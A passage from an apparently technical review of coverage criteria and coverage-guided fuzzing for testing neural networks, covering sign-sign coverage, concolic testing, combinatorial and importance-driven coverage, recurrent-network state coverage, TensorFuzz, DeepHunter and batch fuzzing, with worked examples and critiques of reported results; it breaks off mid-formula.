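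Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the matrix instead. It is related to the volume of the cloud of activations, and is 56 for $\Sigma_1$ and 48 for $\Sigma_2$. They admit that it takes more computation and would not fix the other defects. They don't mention that the determinant is zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as the suite has tests, or contains one neuron whose activation never changes. The suite {a, b, c} scores zero for this reason, and suites would often score zero on large layers too.

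Adding up the layers is also a problem because the last layer dominates the total. Kim and colleagues found that it accounted for more than 89% of the total for every network and dataset they tried. In the small network, the variance for {a, b, c} is 0.142 at the output and 0.045 in the hidden layer, so the output accounts for 76% of the total. In practice, NLC mostly measures how widely the network's final scores vary. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, as code coverage tools do for files and functions.

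Their last objection is to the experiments. They accept that the fuzzing study was properly designed, but dispute the assumption that a more varied or more error-prone suite must have higher coverage. A suite of only rare cases could find many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. They also question whether the noisy copies were less varied, because copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced nearly the same average histogram of activations as the full test set. This argument is weak, since 100 representative images can match the average of 10,000 separate photographs without being nearly as varied.

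Kim and colleagues' other counterexample used 101 mutants, copies of a CIFAR-10 network with deliberately inserted training faults. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them, and a set with perturbations that left the network's answers unchanged detected 46. The difference is small and they call the experiment preliminary, but it weakens the assumption that the perturbed images must be worse at revealing faults. Such perturbations move an image closer to the point where the network changes its answer, and a slightly faulty copy may already give a different answer there.

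## Coverage of neuron combinations, and solving for the missing inputs

Neuron coverage doesn't require a test that activates two particular neurons together, such as the nose and red neurons in the clown example. Starting in 2018, researchers proposed criteria that count combinations of neurons. A random search can easily miss a particular combination, so some researchers also wrote the missing combination as a set of inequalities and used a solver to compute an input that produces it.

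### Showing that each condition matters

Aviation guidance requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most safety-critical software. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) notes that ISO 26262, a standard for cars, also requires it at the highest integrity level. A decision is a true-or-false expression, and its conditions are the simple comparisons inside it. For each condition, MC/DC requires two tests that show the decision changing when only that condition changes.

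Take the decision "(p > 3 or q = 0) and r ≠ 4". Four tests are enough:

| Test | p > 3 | q = 0 | r ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | false | true | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the condition on p, tests 1 and 3 the condition on q, and tests 3 and 4 the condition on r. A weaker suite might contain one test with all three conditions true and another with all three false. Every condition and the decision would then take both values, but the suite would not detect that a programmer had written "and" instead of "or", a mistake that test 2 exposes.

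### Four criteria for pairs of neurons

Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. They reason that deeper neurons represent more complex features, so testers should check how simple features affect complex ones.

A neuron here is on if its weighted sum $u$, before ReLU, is zero or more, and off if the sum is negative. Let $s_{k,i}(x)$ be +1 if neuron $i$ of layer $k$ is on for input $x$, and −1 if it is off. Two tests $x$ and $x'$ give sign-sign (SS) coverage of the pair $(n_{k,i},\, n_{k+1,j})$ if

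$$s_{k,i}(x) \neq s_{k,i}(x'), \qquad s_{k,l}(x) = s_{k,l}(x') \;\text{ for all } l \neq i, \qquad s_{k+1,j}(x) \neq s_{k+1,j}(x').$$

In the small network, the sums for $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are 0.7, −0.7 and 0.1 at input a, and 0.5, −0.5 and −0.3 at input b. Only $h_3$ changes sign. The output also changes sign, from 0.3 to −0.5, so a and b cover the pair $(h_3, o)$.

A neuron can also switch when no neuron in the layer before it does, or change its value a great deal without switching. Sun and colleagues added three criteria for these cases:

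| Criterion | Earlier layer | Later neuron | Example for the output $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | One neuron switches | Switches | a and b |
| Distance-sign (DS) | None switches, and the values move only a little | Switches | a and (0.88, 0.18) |
| Sign-value (SV) | One neuron switches | Changes value without switching | b and (0.88, 0.18) |
| Distance-value (DV) | None switches, and the values move only a little | Changes value without switching | d and (0.95, 0.2) |

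The DS example is the adversarial pair that FGSM found. This pair does not count toward SS coverage, because all three hidden neurons keep their signs while the class changes.

The value criteria need a rule for how much change is enough. Sun and colleagues' experiments required the later neuron's value to grow by a factor of at least 2 for SV and 5 for DV, thresholds they admit are experimental. The output changes from −0.1 to −0.5 in the SV example, and from 0.1 to 0.75 in the DV example. The researchers also left the distance limit unspecified to save time, so their DS and DV tests may involve larger changes than the definitions were meant to allow.

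### Goals that almost no input can meet

Covering $(h_1, o)$ is much harder than covering $(h_3, o)$. The sums for $h_1$ and $h_2$ are $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, so one neuron switches off as the other switches on, except on the line $x_1 = x_2$, where both sums are zero and both neurons count as on.

The inputs (0.18, 0.88) and (0.53, 0.53) meet the goal. At the first, $h_1$ is off, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are on, and $o$ is −0.1. At the second, all three neurons are on and $o$ is 0.6. Of the three, only $h_1$ switches between the two inputs, and the output changes sign.

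However, $h_1$ did not cause the change, because its activation is 0 for both inputs. The activation of $h_3$ also stays the same, at 0.06, so the change comes entirely from $h_2$, whose activation falls from 0.7 to 0 while still counting as on. In ordinary MC/DC, a condition that stays true has not changed, but a neuron that stays on can have any value from zero upwards. SS coverage is therefore weaker evidence that one neuron independently affects another.

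A random search will practically never land on the line if inputs can be any real numbers, but one input in 256 lies on it if each input has 256 grey levels. Trained neurons are unlikely to be exact opposites like these, but two closely related neurons can leave only a narrow band of suitable inputs. For example, with a bias of −0.01 on $h_2$, both neurons would be off for about 1% of inputs. A tester with 87% coverage therefore can't tell from that percentage whether the remaining goals are impossible or just hard to reach.

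### How much more the criteria demand

Sun and colleagues proposed these criteria partly because neuron coverage was too easy to satisfy. They trained ten small MNIST networks, each with three to five hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons. For each network, they picked 25 test images at random and gave the black pixels small random values between 0 and 0.1. These images reached almost 100% neuron coverage on all ten networks, but none of them was an adversarial example.

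The result depends on the threshold, which was zero, so any neuron with a positive sum counted as covered. With DeepXplore's rescaling and a threshold of 0.75, even the full MNIST test set left many neurons uncovered.

Sun and colleagues also proved an ordering of the criteria by strength. Full SS coverage implies full neuron coverage, because covering a pair requires a test in which the later neuron is on. The reverse is false. In the small network, the suite {a, c} activates all three hidden neurons, but $h_1$ and $h_2$ switch together and the output stays positive, so SS coverage of the three hidden-output pairs is zero. The strongest criterion in the ordering comes from Wicker and colleagues' search and requires a test in every cell of a fine grid over the input space. None of the four new criteria implies another.

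They extended the ordering to DeepGauge by proving that SV coverage can be at least as strong as multisection and boundary coverage. But the proofs rely on defining a value change to fit the criterion being compared, for instance as "the value falls in the third section of the neuron's range". With the factor of 2 used in the experiments, SV coverage is not guaranteed to be as strong. A stronger criterion also requires more tests, but those tests may not find more faults.

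### Computing an input with linear programming

Finding an input that produces a given combination is difficult in general because each ReLU may be on or off, and the number of possible patterns doubles with each added neuron. Sun and colleagues avoid this by fixing the pattern in advance. Each ReLU then always copies its sum or always outputs zero, so the network becomes a linear function. The desired combination can be written as a list of linear inequalities, and a linear programming solver can find the nearest input that satisfies them.

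Suppose the solver starts from a and must cover $(h_3, o)$. The inequalities keep $h_1$ on and $h_2$ off, and turn $h_3$ and the output negative:

$$x_1 - x_2 \geq 0, \qquad x_2 - x_1 < 0, \qquad x_1 + x_2 - 1 < 0, \qquad -(x_1 - x_2) < 0.$$

The nearest solutions in $L_\infty$ distance lower both inputs by just over 0.05, to about (0.85, 0.15), where $o$ is −0.7. Such an input is a failure if a's neighbourhood belongs to class A. Darkening a by 0.015 brings the output to zero, so the nearest failure is less than a third as far away. The solver must go further because SS coverage also requires $h_3$ to switch off.

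For the pair $(h_1, o)$, the solver finds no solution from a, because it would have to turn $h_1$ off while keeping $h_2$ off. It also finds none from c, because the output would have to become negative, which never happens on the line $x_1 = x_2$ when $h_3$ is on. From (0.18, 0.88), it finds (0.53, 0.53). A failed attempt from one starting image therefore doesn't prove that the goal is impossible. In deeper networks the method also fixes the signs in all earlier layers, which SS coverage doesn't require, so it may miss solutions. Sun and colleagues try up to 40 correctly classified images for each pair.

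On the ten MNIST networks, SS coverage reached 86.7% to 100%, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial. The adversarial percentages include pairs that are far apart, because Sun and colleagues deliberately set a large distance limit and then plotted how the count varied with distance. They are therefore not comparable with the success rates of attacks under a small limit. Sun and colleagues also didn't compare their method with a solver aimed at arbitrary patterns, so the experiment doesn't establish that the criteria led to the failures.

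Each solver call took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, the 23,602 pairs in the largest of the ten networks would take three to six hours even with only one call each. To save time, Sun and colleagues also tried using only the ten largest incoming weights of each neuron. This cut the SS suite for that network from 20,459 test pairs to 2,806, and across the ten networks, coverage and the share of adversarial pairs stayed about the same.

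They also applied the method to a convolutional network with 14,208 hidden neurons, but reported results only for selected groups of neurons. The constraint-based verifiers they cite could handle only a few hundred hidden neurons, though those tools are built for the harder task of proving that no failure exists.

### Concolic testing

Concolic testing alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and reasoning about it symbolically. Running the leap-year function on 2023 follows the path where neither 400 nor 100 divides the year. The tool then picks an unexplored path, such as the one where 100 divides the year but 400 does not, and uses a solver to find a matching year, for example 1900.

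Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called DeepConcolic that does the same for neural networks. It accepts several coverage criteria and can start from a single image:

1. Run the network on every input in the suite and remove the goals that these inputs already meet.
2. Rank the remaining goals by how close an existing test comes to meeting them, and choose the closest goal and its test.
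3. Write the required activation pattern as constraints, and solve for the nearest input that satisfies them.
4. Check that the new input lies within a set distance of a correctly labelled one. If it does, add it to the suite. If not, try again until the computing budget for that goal runs out.
5. When no achievable goals remain, compare the network's class for each test with its class for the nearest labelled input. A difference counts as a failure.

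Suppose the suite contains only b and the criterion is neuron coverage. The neurons $h_2$ and $h_3$ are off, with sums of −0.5 and −0.3, so the tool chooses $h_3$, whose sum is closer to zero. The constraint is $x_1 + x_2 - 1 \geq 0$, and the nearest solution raises both inputs by 0.15, to (0.75, 0.25). Unlike DeepXplore's gradient, the solver works with the sum before ReLU, so it can activate $h_3$ from b. At the new input $h_3$ is exactly 0, which counts as on, so the test increases coverage but leaves the output at −0.5.

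Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, starting each from one random image:

| Dataset | DeepConcolic, $L_\infty$ | DeepConcolic, $L_0$ | DeepXplore, three image rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.60% | 95.91% | 80.77% to 82.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.98% | 98.63% | 77.56% to 83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached higher neuron coverage than DeepXplore in every case. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while the concolic experiments had a limit of 12 hours. Starting from one image puts DeepXplore at a disadvantage, since it normally works through many seeds.

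The share of tests that were adversarial varied widely. These are the figures for changes of up to 0.3 in $L_\infty$ distance:

| Criterion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% |

SS coverage is provably stronger than neuron coverage, yet its tests contained the smallest share of failures on both datasets. Although the SS and boundary runs also differed from the others in starting with 1,000 images and targeting only some of the neurons, the results give no reason to expect a more demanding criterion to find more failures. With $L_0$ instead of $L_\infty$ as the distance measure, the failure share for neuron coverage fell to 0.53% on MNIST and rose to 5.59% on CIFAR-10.

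Running time limited the method. Sun and colleagues tested only some of the neurons to speed up the SS and boundary runs. For SS coverage under $L_0$, which linear programming can't handle, the alternative solver was so slow that they left the result out. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, also criticises concolic methods for concentrating on neuron activation, which it describes as a shallow representation of a network's behaviour.

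DeepConcolic can also search for places where a network is unusually sensitive. It measures sensitivity by the Lipschitz ratio, which is the change in the network's output between two inputs divided by the distance between them. In the small network, going from a to (0.88, 0.18) changes the output by 0.4 over an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.02, a ratio of 20. Around one MNIST image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs of inputs was 3.23, whereas DeepConcolic reached 10.38. DeepConcolic found its pairs by a step-by-step numerical search rather than by solving inequalities. The ratio is easier to interpret than a coverage percentage because a high ratio means that a small change to the input can have a large effect on the output.

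### Combinations within a layer

SS coverage doesn't require two neurons in the same layer to be active together. In *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed criteria that do require this, in a tool called DeepCT. They borrowed the idea from testing software with many settings. Most faults in such software involve only a few settings at once, so testers try every combination of any two or three settings instead of every combination of all of them.

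For each group of $t$ neurons in a layer, DeepCT lists the $2^t$ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Sparse coverage is the share of groups for which the suite has produced every pattern. Dense coverage is the share of all patterns that it has produced:

$$\text{dense coverage} = \frac{\sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \text{patterns of } \theta \text{ that the suite produces}}{2^t\,|\Theta|},$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of groups. In the small network with $t = 2$, the suite {a, b, c} produces two of the four patterns for $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and three each for $\{h_1, h_3\}$ and $\{h_2, h_3\}$. Dense coverage is 8/12 and sparse coverage is 0/3, although neuron coverage is already complete.

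Adding the input (0.1, 0.6) supplies two of the missing patterns and raises sparse coverage to 2/3. That is the maximum, because no input can complete the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$. DeepCT counts a neuron as active only if its value is above zero, and $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ can't both be positive.

The number of patterns grows quickly with $t$. A layer of 84 neurons has 13,944 patterns for pairs and 762,272 for groups of three. Ma and colleagues tested only pairs, on two MNIST networks with three and five hidden layers of 32 to 84 neurons each. They used linear programming to find inputs that produce the missing patterns, changing each pixel by at most 0.15.

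On the five-layer network, 10,000 random tests reached 1.18% sparse coverage and found no failures. DeepCT's 13,351 tests reached 97.81%, and 9.98% of them were adversarial. The random tests found no failures because Ma and colleagues had already removed every seed image for which random testing had found one. Before the removal, random testing had found failures for 178 of 1,000 seeds on this network and 194 on the other.

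Random testing also did better here than Sun and colleagues reported. They tried 100,000 random changes of up to 0.1 to one image per network and found failures in only one of ten networks. Some images need a much smaller change than others before a network classifies them differently, so testing one image per network gives little evidence about random testing in general.

DeepCT found failures near images where random testing had found none. But Ma and colleagues didn't compare it with a gradient attack, which might have found those failures with much less computation. Ben Braiek and Khomh considered DeepCT's effectiveness on large, complex networks still unproven.

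### Combinations of the most important neurons

Importance-Driven Coverage (IDC), from Gerasimou and colleagues, keeps the number of combinations manageable by using only the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions. It finds them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the neurons of the layer before it, then divides their shares among the previous layer, and so on. If neuron $j$ has activation $v_j$ and a weight $w_{jk}$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, its relevance is

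$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{v_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{i} v_i w_{ik} + \epsilon}\, R_k,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. At input a, the output of 0.3 is made up of −0.7 from $h_1$ and +1.0 from $h_3$. The neuron $h_3$ therefore contributes most to the answer "class A", although its activation is only a seventh of $h_1$'s.

The method adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keeps the $m$ neurons with the highest totals. It then clusters each of these neurons' training activations by value, choosing the number of clusters automatically. IDC is the share of all possible combinations, with one cluster from each neuron, that the tests reach.

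Suppose $h_1$ has clusters centred on 0 and 0.6, and $h_3$ has clusters centred on 0, 0.1 and 0.5, which gives six combinations. If we assign each activation to its nearest centre, inputs a, b and c fall in three different combinations, so IDC is 50%. Input d falls in the same combination as a, so adding it doesn't change IDC.

A layer of 84 neurons with two clusters each has about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ combinations, so using the whole layer would be impossible. Gerasimou and colleagues used 6 to 12 neurons, which gave between 64 and 69,984 combinations. Each test can cover only one combination, so 10,000 images could cover at most 14% of the 69,984.

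To check that the chosen neurons matter, they altered the most relevant pixels and measured how far the activations moved. On LeNet-4, the average distance was 4.79 for the important neurons and 1.09 for randomly chosen ones. This test is partly circular because the same relevance technique selected both the pixels and the neurons.

They also compared adding noise to the most relevant 2% of pixels with adding it to an equal number of random pixels. IDC was always higher for the relevant pixels, but only slightly. With six neurons on LeNet-4, it was 65.8% for the relevant pixels and 64.2% for the random ones. IDC responds to the parts of an image that affect the decision, but a difference that small would give a tester little guidance.

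### States and transitions in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as the sounds in a spoken command, one step at a time. It keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step, so a sound's effect can depend on the sounds before it. Coverage criteria that treat each input as a single pass through the layers don't account for the order of the steps.

DeepStellar (2019), which developed from the same team's earlier tool DeepCruiser, models the internal state as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. According to *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024), the tool compresses the internal state to fewer dimensions and divides the resulting space into a regular grid, whose cells are the states of the chain.

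Suppose the training sequences contain 90 moves from state S1 to S2 and 10 from S1 to S3. The chain gives these moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A test suite that goes from S1 to S2 and then to S3 visits all three states but never makes the direct move from S1 to S3.

DeepStellar has five criteria. Two measure how many of the chain's states and transitions the tests cover, and two more give extra weight to the rare ones. The fifth covers states at the edge of the region the model normally occupies.

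A grid with three dimensions and ten intervals in each has 1,000 cells and up to a million possible transitions, although training sequences may occupy only a small part of them. A coarser grid requires less computation but puts dissimilar states in the same cell. Golshanrad and Faghih argue that both the compression and the fixed grid can lose patterns in the data. Their method instead groups similar internal states into clusters.

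They tested DeepStellar's five criteria and six of their own on recurrent networks for handwritten digits and short voice commands. The networks' accuracy in the areas the criteria covered differed significantly from their overall accuracy. This links the abstract states to errors, which counting visited states alone would not do. But a statistically significant difference can be small, and it doesn't show that a suite with higher coverage will find more faults.

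## Coverage-guided fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer changes existing inputs at random, runs the network on the results and keeps any that reach new coverage. Each attempt takes little more computation than one run of the network, so the fuzzer can make many attempts even if most find nothing new. The solver-based methods instead compute an input for one coverage goal at a time.

AFL and libFuzzer, two popular fuzzers for ordinary programs, have found many serious bugs through coverage-guided fuzzing. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced a similar tool for neural networks. Both TensorFuzz and DLFuzz keep useful inputs as new seeds, but DLFuzz uses gradients to decide how to change them, while TensorFuzz needs no gradients.

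### TensorFuzz's loop

TensorFuzz maintains a corpus, a collection of inputs that at first contains only the seeds. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose an input from the corpus.
2. Change it at random.
3. Run the network on the changed input and record some of its activations.
4. Test the objective, a yes-or-no condition that describes the error the user is looking for. If the input meets it, save the input as a test case.
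5. Find the stored input with the most similar activations. If even that one is farther away than a set distance $L$, add the changed input to the corpus.

A fuzzer's objective can be any condition that a program can check, such as "the output is not a number" or "two versions of the network disagree". A gradient search needs a quantity that rises as the input gets closer to an error, and many errors have no such quantity.

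In step 2, TensorFuzz adds random noise to images. The user can also limit the $L_\infty$ distance from the original seed, and this limit applies however many times TensorFuzz changes the image. For text, the tool deletes, adds or replaces one character at a random position.

Step 1 favours recent additions. If input $c_k$ joined the corpus at time $t_k$, the probability of choosing it at time $t$ is

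$$p(c_k, t) = \frac{e^{t_k - t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j - t}}.$$

If three inputs joined the corpus at times 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities of being chosen are 9%, 24% and 67%. Odena and Goodfellow reasoned that changing a recent input is more likely to produce new coverage. Choosing uniformly at random also worked acceptably, but they found that favoring recent inputs was faster.

### Distance instead of neuron coverage

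A fuzzer needs a coverage measure that is hard to maximize, because the measure gives no more guidance once the corpus has covered everything. Odena and Goodfellow rejected neuron coverage partly because Sun and colleagues had found that 25 images could bring it close to 100%. They expected boundary coverage to reach its maximum quickly too, since it also treats each neuron separately. Sign-sign coverage is harder to satisfy, but it assumes that ReLU neurons form a simple sequence of layers, which isn't true of many modern networks. Storing every new set of activations would be no better, because almost every input would count as new.

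The distance $L$ is a compromise between these extremes. Suppose TensorFuzz tracks the three hidden neurons of the small network, and the corpus contains only a, with activations (0.7, 0, 0.1). The Euclidean distance from a is 0.20 for d, 0.22 for b, 0.99 for c and 0.04 for the adversarial point (0.88, 0.18). TensorFuzz keeps b, c and d with $L = 0.1$, only c with $L = 0.3$, and all four inputs with $L = 0.03$. Under neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, a and c together cover all three neurons, so no other input could count as new.

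TensorFuzz reports the adversarial point as a failure at every setting of $L$, because the objective doesn't depend on $L$. The setting only determines which inputs the fuzzer keeps for further mutation. If $L$ is too small, the corpus fills with near-copies, and if it is too large, the fuzzer discards inputs that might have led to failures. A good value depends on the network and on which activations the user tracks. The measure also gives no percentage, so a fuzzer can use it to detect new inputs, but it doesn't show how thorough the test suite is.

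Comparing each input with the whole corpus would be slow, so TensorFuzz uses an approximate nearest-neighbour search. The search may miss the closest stored input, causing the fuzzer to keep a new input that adds no coverage. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the logits (the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities) or the layer just before them. This saves computation but can hide internal differences. In the small network, a and c both give an output of 0.3, so a fuzzer that tracked only the output would discard c even though it activates a different neuron.

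### Three searches for rare errors

Odena and Goodfellow first looked for inputs that make a network produce NaN ("not a number"), the value that computer arithmetic returns for undefined results. For example, 32-bit arithmetic turns $e^z$ into infinity when $z$ exceeds about 88, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. They deliberately wrote a digit classifier's loss function badly so that such errors could occur. The trained classifier reached 98% validation accuracy, and no MNIST image triggered an error. In all ten runs, TensorFuzz found an input that triggered one, while random search found none in ten runs with 100,000 samples.

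TensorFuzz's measure of novelty is probably well suited to finding inputs that produce NaN. If the tool tracks the logits, it keeps inputs whose logits are far from earlier ones, and very large logits are a common cause of NaN.

TensorFuzz was also used to find errors caused by quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network runs faster or takes less memory. A classifier trained with 32-bit numbers and a copy with its weights and activations cut to 16 bits agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz then searched within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.4 around test images and found disagreements for 70% of the images tried. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of changes.

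Rounding can change the class only where the 32-bit network's top two scores are almost tied, so the search had to find points very close to a boundary between classes. Such boundaries are probably easy to reach within a distance of 0.4 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, since FGSM fooled a similar classifier on most digits with a change of only 0.25. The 70% figure therefore shows that TensorFuzz is good at finding boundaries, but gives little evidence of how much harm quantization does in ordinary use.

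In the third experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a language model on Shakespeare's text to continue a passage one character at a time. They chose ten words that it should not produce and fuzzed the opening text, measuring coverage by the model's internal state after it had processed that text. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the words, compared with one for random search. Both methods also got it to repeat words too often. Each method was run only once, so the difference could be partly due to luck.

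The random baseline leaves some doubt about why TensorFuzz did better in all three experiments. If random search altered only the original seeds, it could not build up changes over many steps as TensorFuzz does, and the advantage might come from this accumulation rather than from choosing inputs by distance. A better control would keep altered inputs at random, at the same rate as TensorFuzz keeps new ones.

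A later version of *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, adds property-based testing, in which the user states a property that a function should always have and the tool generates inputs to check it. Its abstract replaces the language-model example with two more practical uses: finding broken loss functions in popular GitHub projects and improving the performance of TensorFlow, the machine learning library on which the tool runs. The first use partly answers the objection that the original NaN error was planted.

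### DeepHunter: keeping the label through many changes

In TensorFuzz, the user defines what counts as an error. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) looks for wrong classifications, so it needs changes that preserve an image's label, and it uses eight. Four alter pixel values by changing the contrast or brightness, blurring the image or adding noise. The other four are affine transformations, which move pixels by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating the image. DeepHunter reports an error if the network classifies a seed correctly but gives the changed image a different class.

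Even if each change is harmless, a fuzzer keeps altering its own results, and many small changes can add up to an unrecognisable image. *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the preprint that introduced the tool, limits the total difference between a changed image $x'$ and a reference image $x$ with $n$ pixels:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \begin{cases} 255 & \text{if } \|x' - x\|_0 < \alpha n, \\ 255\,\beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

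The size of each pixel's change is limited only when many pixels change. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.2$, up to 15 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image may take any value, but if 16 or more change, none may change by more than 51 on the 0–255 grey scale.

A fuzzer that Huawei (2019) based on DeepHunter uses these values, but its code has the two cases the wrong way round. An image passes the check whenever more than 2% of its pixel values have changed, however large the changes are. The code applies the limit of 51 only to images with few changed pixels, where DeepHunter applies no limit.

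DeepHunter treats affine transformations separately because shifting an image slightly can change a large share of its pixels without changing what it shows. It measures later pixel changes against a reference image that it has shifted or rotated in the same way. It also allows only one affine transformation in each image's history, because its developers found that repeated ones often produced invalid images. Xie and colleagues report that 98% of the generated tests were valid.

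DeepHunter sends misclassified images straight to the output and adds a correctly classified image to its queue of seeds only if it raises coverage. Unlike TensorFuzz, it therefore never generates new images from one that was misclassified. The user can measure coverage with neuron coverage or any of four DeepGauge criteria. For each criterion, the tool keeps a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every neuron or every section of a neuron's range. An image raises coverage if it changes at least one zero to a one.

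### Which seeds and criteria found more errors

Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, ran DeepHunter for 2,000 iterations on LeNet-4, starting from 500 correctly classified digits. They compared four ways of choosing the next seed, with neuron coverage as the criterion:

| Seed selection | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Less likely the more often DeepHunter has used the seed | 2,096 |
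| Uniformly at random | 2,030 |
| Newest first, TensorFuzz's rule | 680 |
| Newest first, DeepTest's rule | 677 |

Testing without coverage guidance found 390 errors. The two rules that favour new seeds did much worse than random choice, although Odena and Goodfellow had preferred such a rule. One likely reason is that these rules concentrate on a few recent images and neglect most of the 500 seeds. Those recent images are also closer to the limit on how much DeepHunter allows an image to change. In Odena and Goodfellow's search for NaN, making a long series of changes to one image may have been an advantage.

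The row for TensorFuzz covers only its selection rule, which Xie and colleagues tested inside DeepHunter, with DeepHunter's image changes and with neuron coverage in place of TensorFuzz's distance measure. The gap between the best two rules is too small to favour either without repeated runs. It is clearer that spreading effort over many seeds worked better than concentrating on the latest ones, and the main *DeepHunter* paper found the same in larger experiments.

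With the best selection rule, the criteria gave these results on the same network:

| Coverage criterion | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | 2,096 |
| Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) | 2,032 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | 1,858 |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | 1,743 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | 1,124 |

All five criteria found more errors than the unguided run. Neuron coverage, the simplest, found the most, and KMNC, which has the most entries to cover, found the fewest of the five. However, neuron coverage found only 64 more errors than top-k neuron coverage, and a ranking from one small network may not hold for others.

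The best coverage criterion may also depend on the kind of error. Xie and colleagues found that criteria for activations outside the normal range tended to be more useful for finding disagreements caused by quantization. On MobileNet, an image classifier designed for phones, DeepHunter found four times as many of these disagreements as TensorFuzz. *DeepEvolution* (2019) instead used metaheuristics, general-purpose search methods such as genetic algorithms, to look for tests that raise coverage. Most of these metaheuristics found more quantization disagreements than TensorFuzz when both tools generated the same number of tests from each original image.

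### Fuzzing in batches

A graphics processor can run a network on a hundred images in little more time than on one. TensorFuzz ran the network on batches, but it still changed inputs and checked coverage outside the graphics processor. Zhang and Sui (2026) moved the whole fuzzing loop into batch operations in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*.

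The fuzzer tests many specifications at once. Each specification consists of a seed image, a permitted range for every pixel and the class that the network should keep returning. The tool adds a layer before the network that forces the pixels of each changed image back into their permitted ranges, and a layer after the network that checks the class. A single pass through this extended network therefore tests one changed image for every specification in the batch.

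The size of the changes depends on the permitted ranges. Suppose that at point a in the small network, $x_1$ may change by up to 0.02 in either direction and $x_2$ by up to 0.2, so the ranges are 0.04 and 0.4 wide. With a scale factor of 0.1, the fuzzer can use separate steps of 0.004 for $x_1$ and 0.04 for $x_2$, or use a tenth of the average range, 0.022, for both. With the shared step, $x_1$ reaches its limit in one step, while $x_2$ needs about nine. On one benchmark, the fuzzer found 27% more failures with separate steps when the scale factor was very small, but they made little difference at the usual setting.

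Zhang and Sui compared the batch fuzzer with a loop that handles one input at a time. The table gives the results with separate steps. A violation is an input within the permitted range that the network misclassifies.

| Benchmark | Method | Inputs per second | Violations | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | One at a time | 79.6 | 19,229 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Batch | 417.9 | 75,208 | 100% |
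| CIFAR-100 | One at a time | 15.2 | 14,562 | 57.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | Batch | 524.0 | 61,527 | 64.07% |
| TinyImageNet | One at a time | 10.9 | 16,890 | 59.04% |
| TinyImageNet | Batch | 430.7 | 25,274 | 70.04% |

The batch fuzzer was 5 to 40 times as fast as the loop that tested one specification at a time. It found about four times as many violations on two benchmarks and 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. It had 60 seconds for a whole batch, whereas the loop had 60 seconds for each specification, or more than three hours for the 199 in TinyImageNet.

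These figures don't directly measure progress over DeepHunter or TensorFuzz, because Zhang and Sui wrote the one-at-a-time loop themselves. They explain that TensorFuzz hasn't been maintained since 2019 and can't read their specifications. They also say that DeepHunter has no official open-source version, although Xie and colleagues' paper on the tool links to its source code. DeepHunter found its 2,096 errors on LeNet-4 in about eight minutes, while their batch fuzzer found more than ten times as many on TinyImageNet in one minute, but this comparison is rough because the networks, hardware and image changes were different. On average, half of the batch fuzzer's changes are gradient attacks (FGSM or PGD), so many of the errors it finds may come from those attacks.

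The one-at-a-time loop recorded its first violation after 60.12 to 60.18 seconds on all three benchmarks, just as its first time slot ended. It may have reported results only at the end of each slot. If so, comparing these times with the batch fuzzer's 0.06 to 1.2 seconds exaggerates the batch fuzzer's advantage.

The number of violations is also a poor guide to how many different weaknesses the fuzzer found. At 430.7 inputs per second, a 60-second run on TinyImageNet generates about 25,800 inputs, so the 25,274 violations would be nearly all of them. The way the fuzzer chooses its seeds could explain this. It keeps every violating input and selects seeds in proportion to their "energy":

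$$e = \max(10q + 100v,\; 0.1),$$

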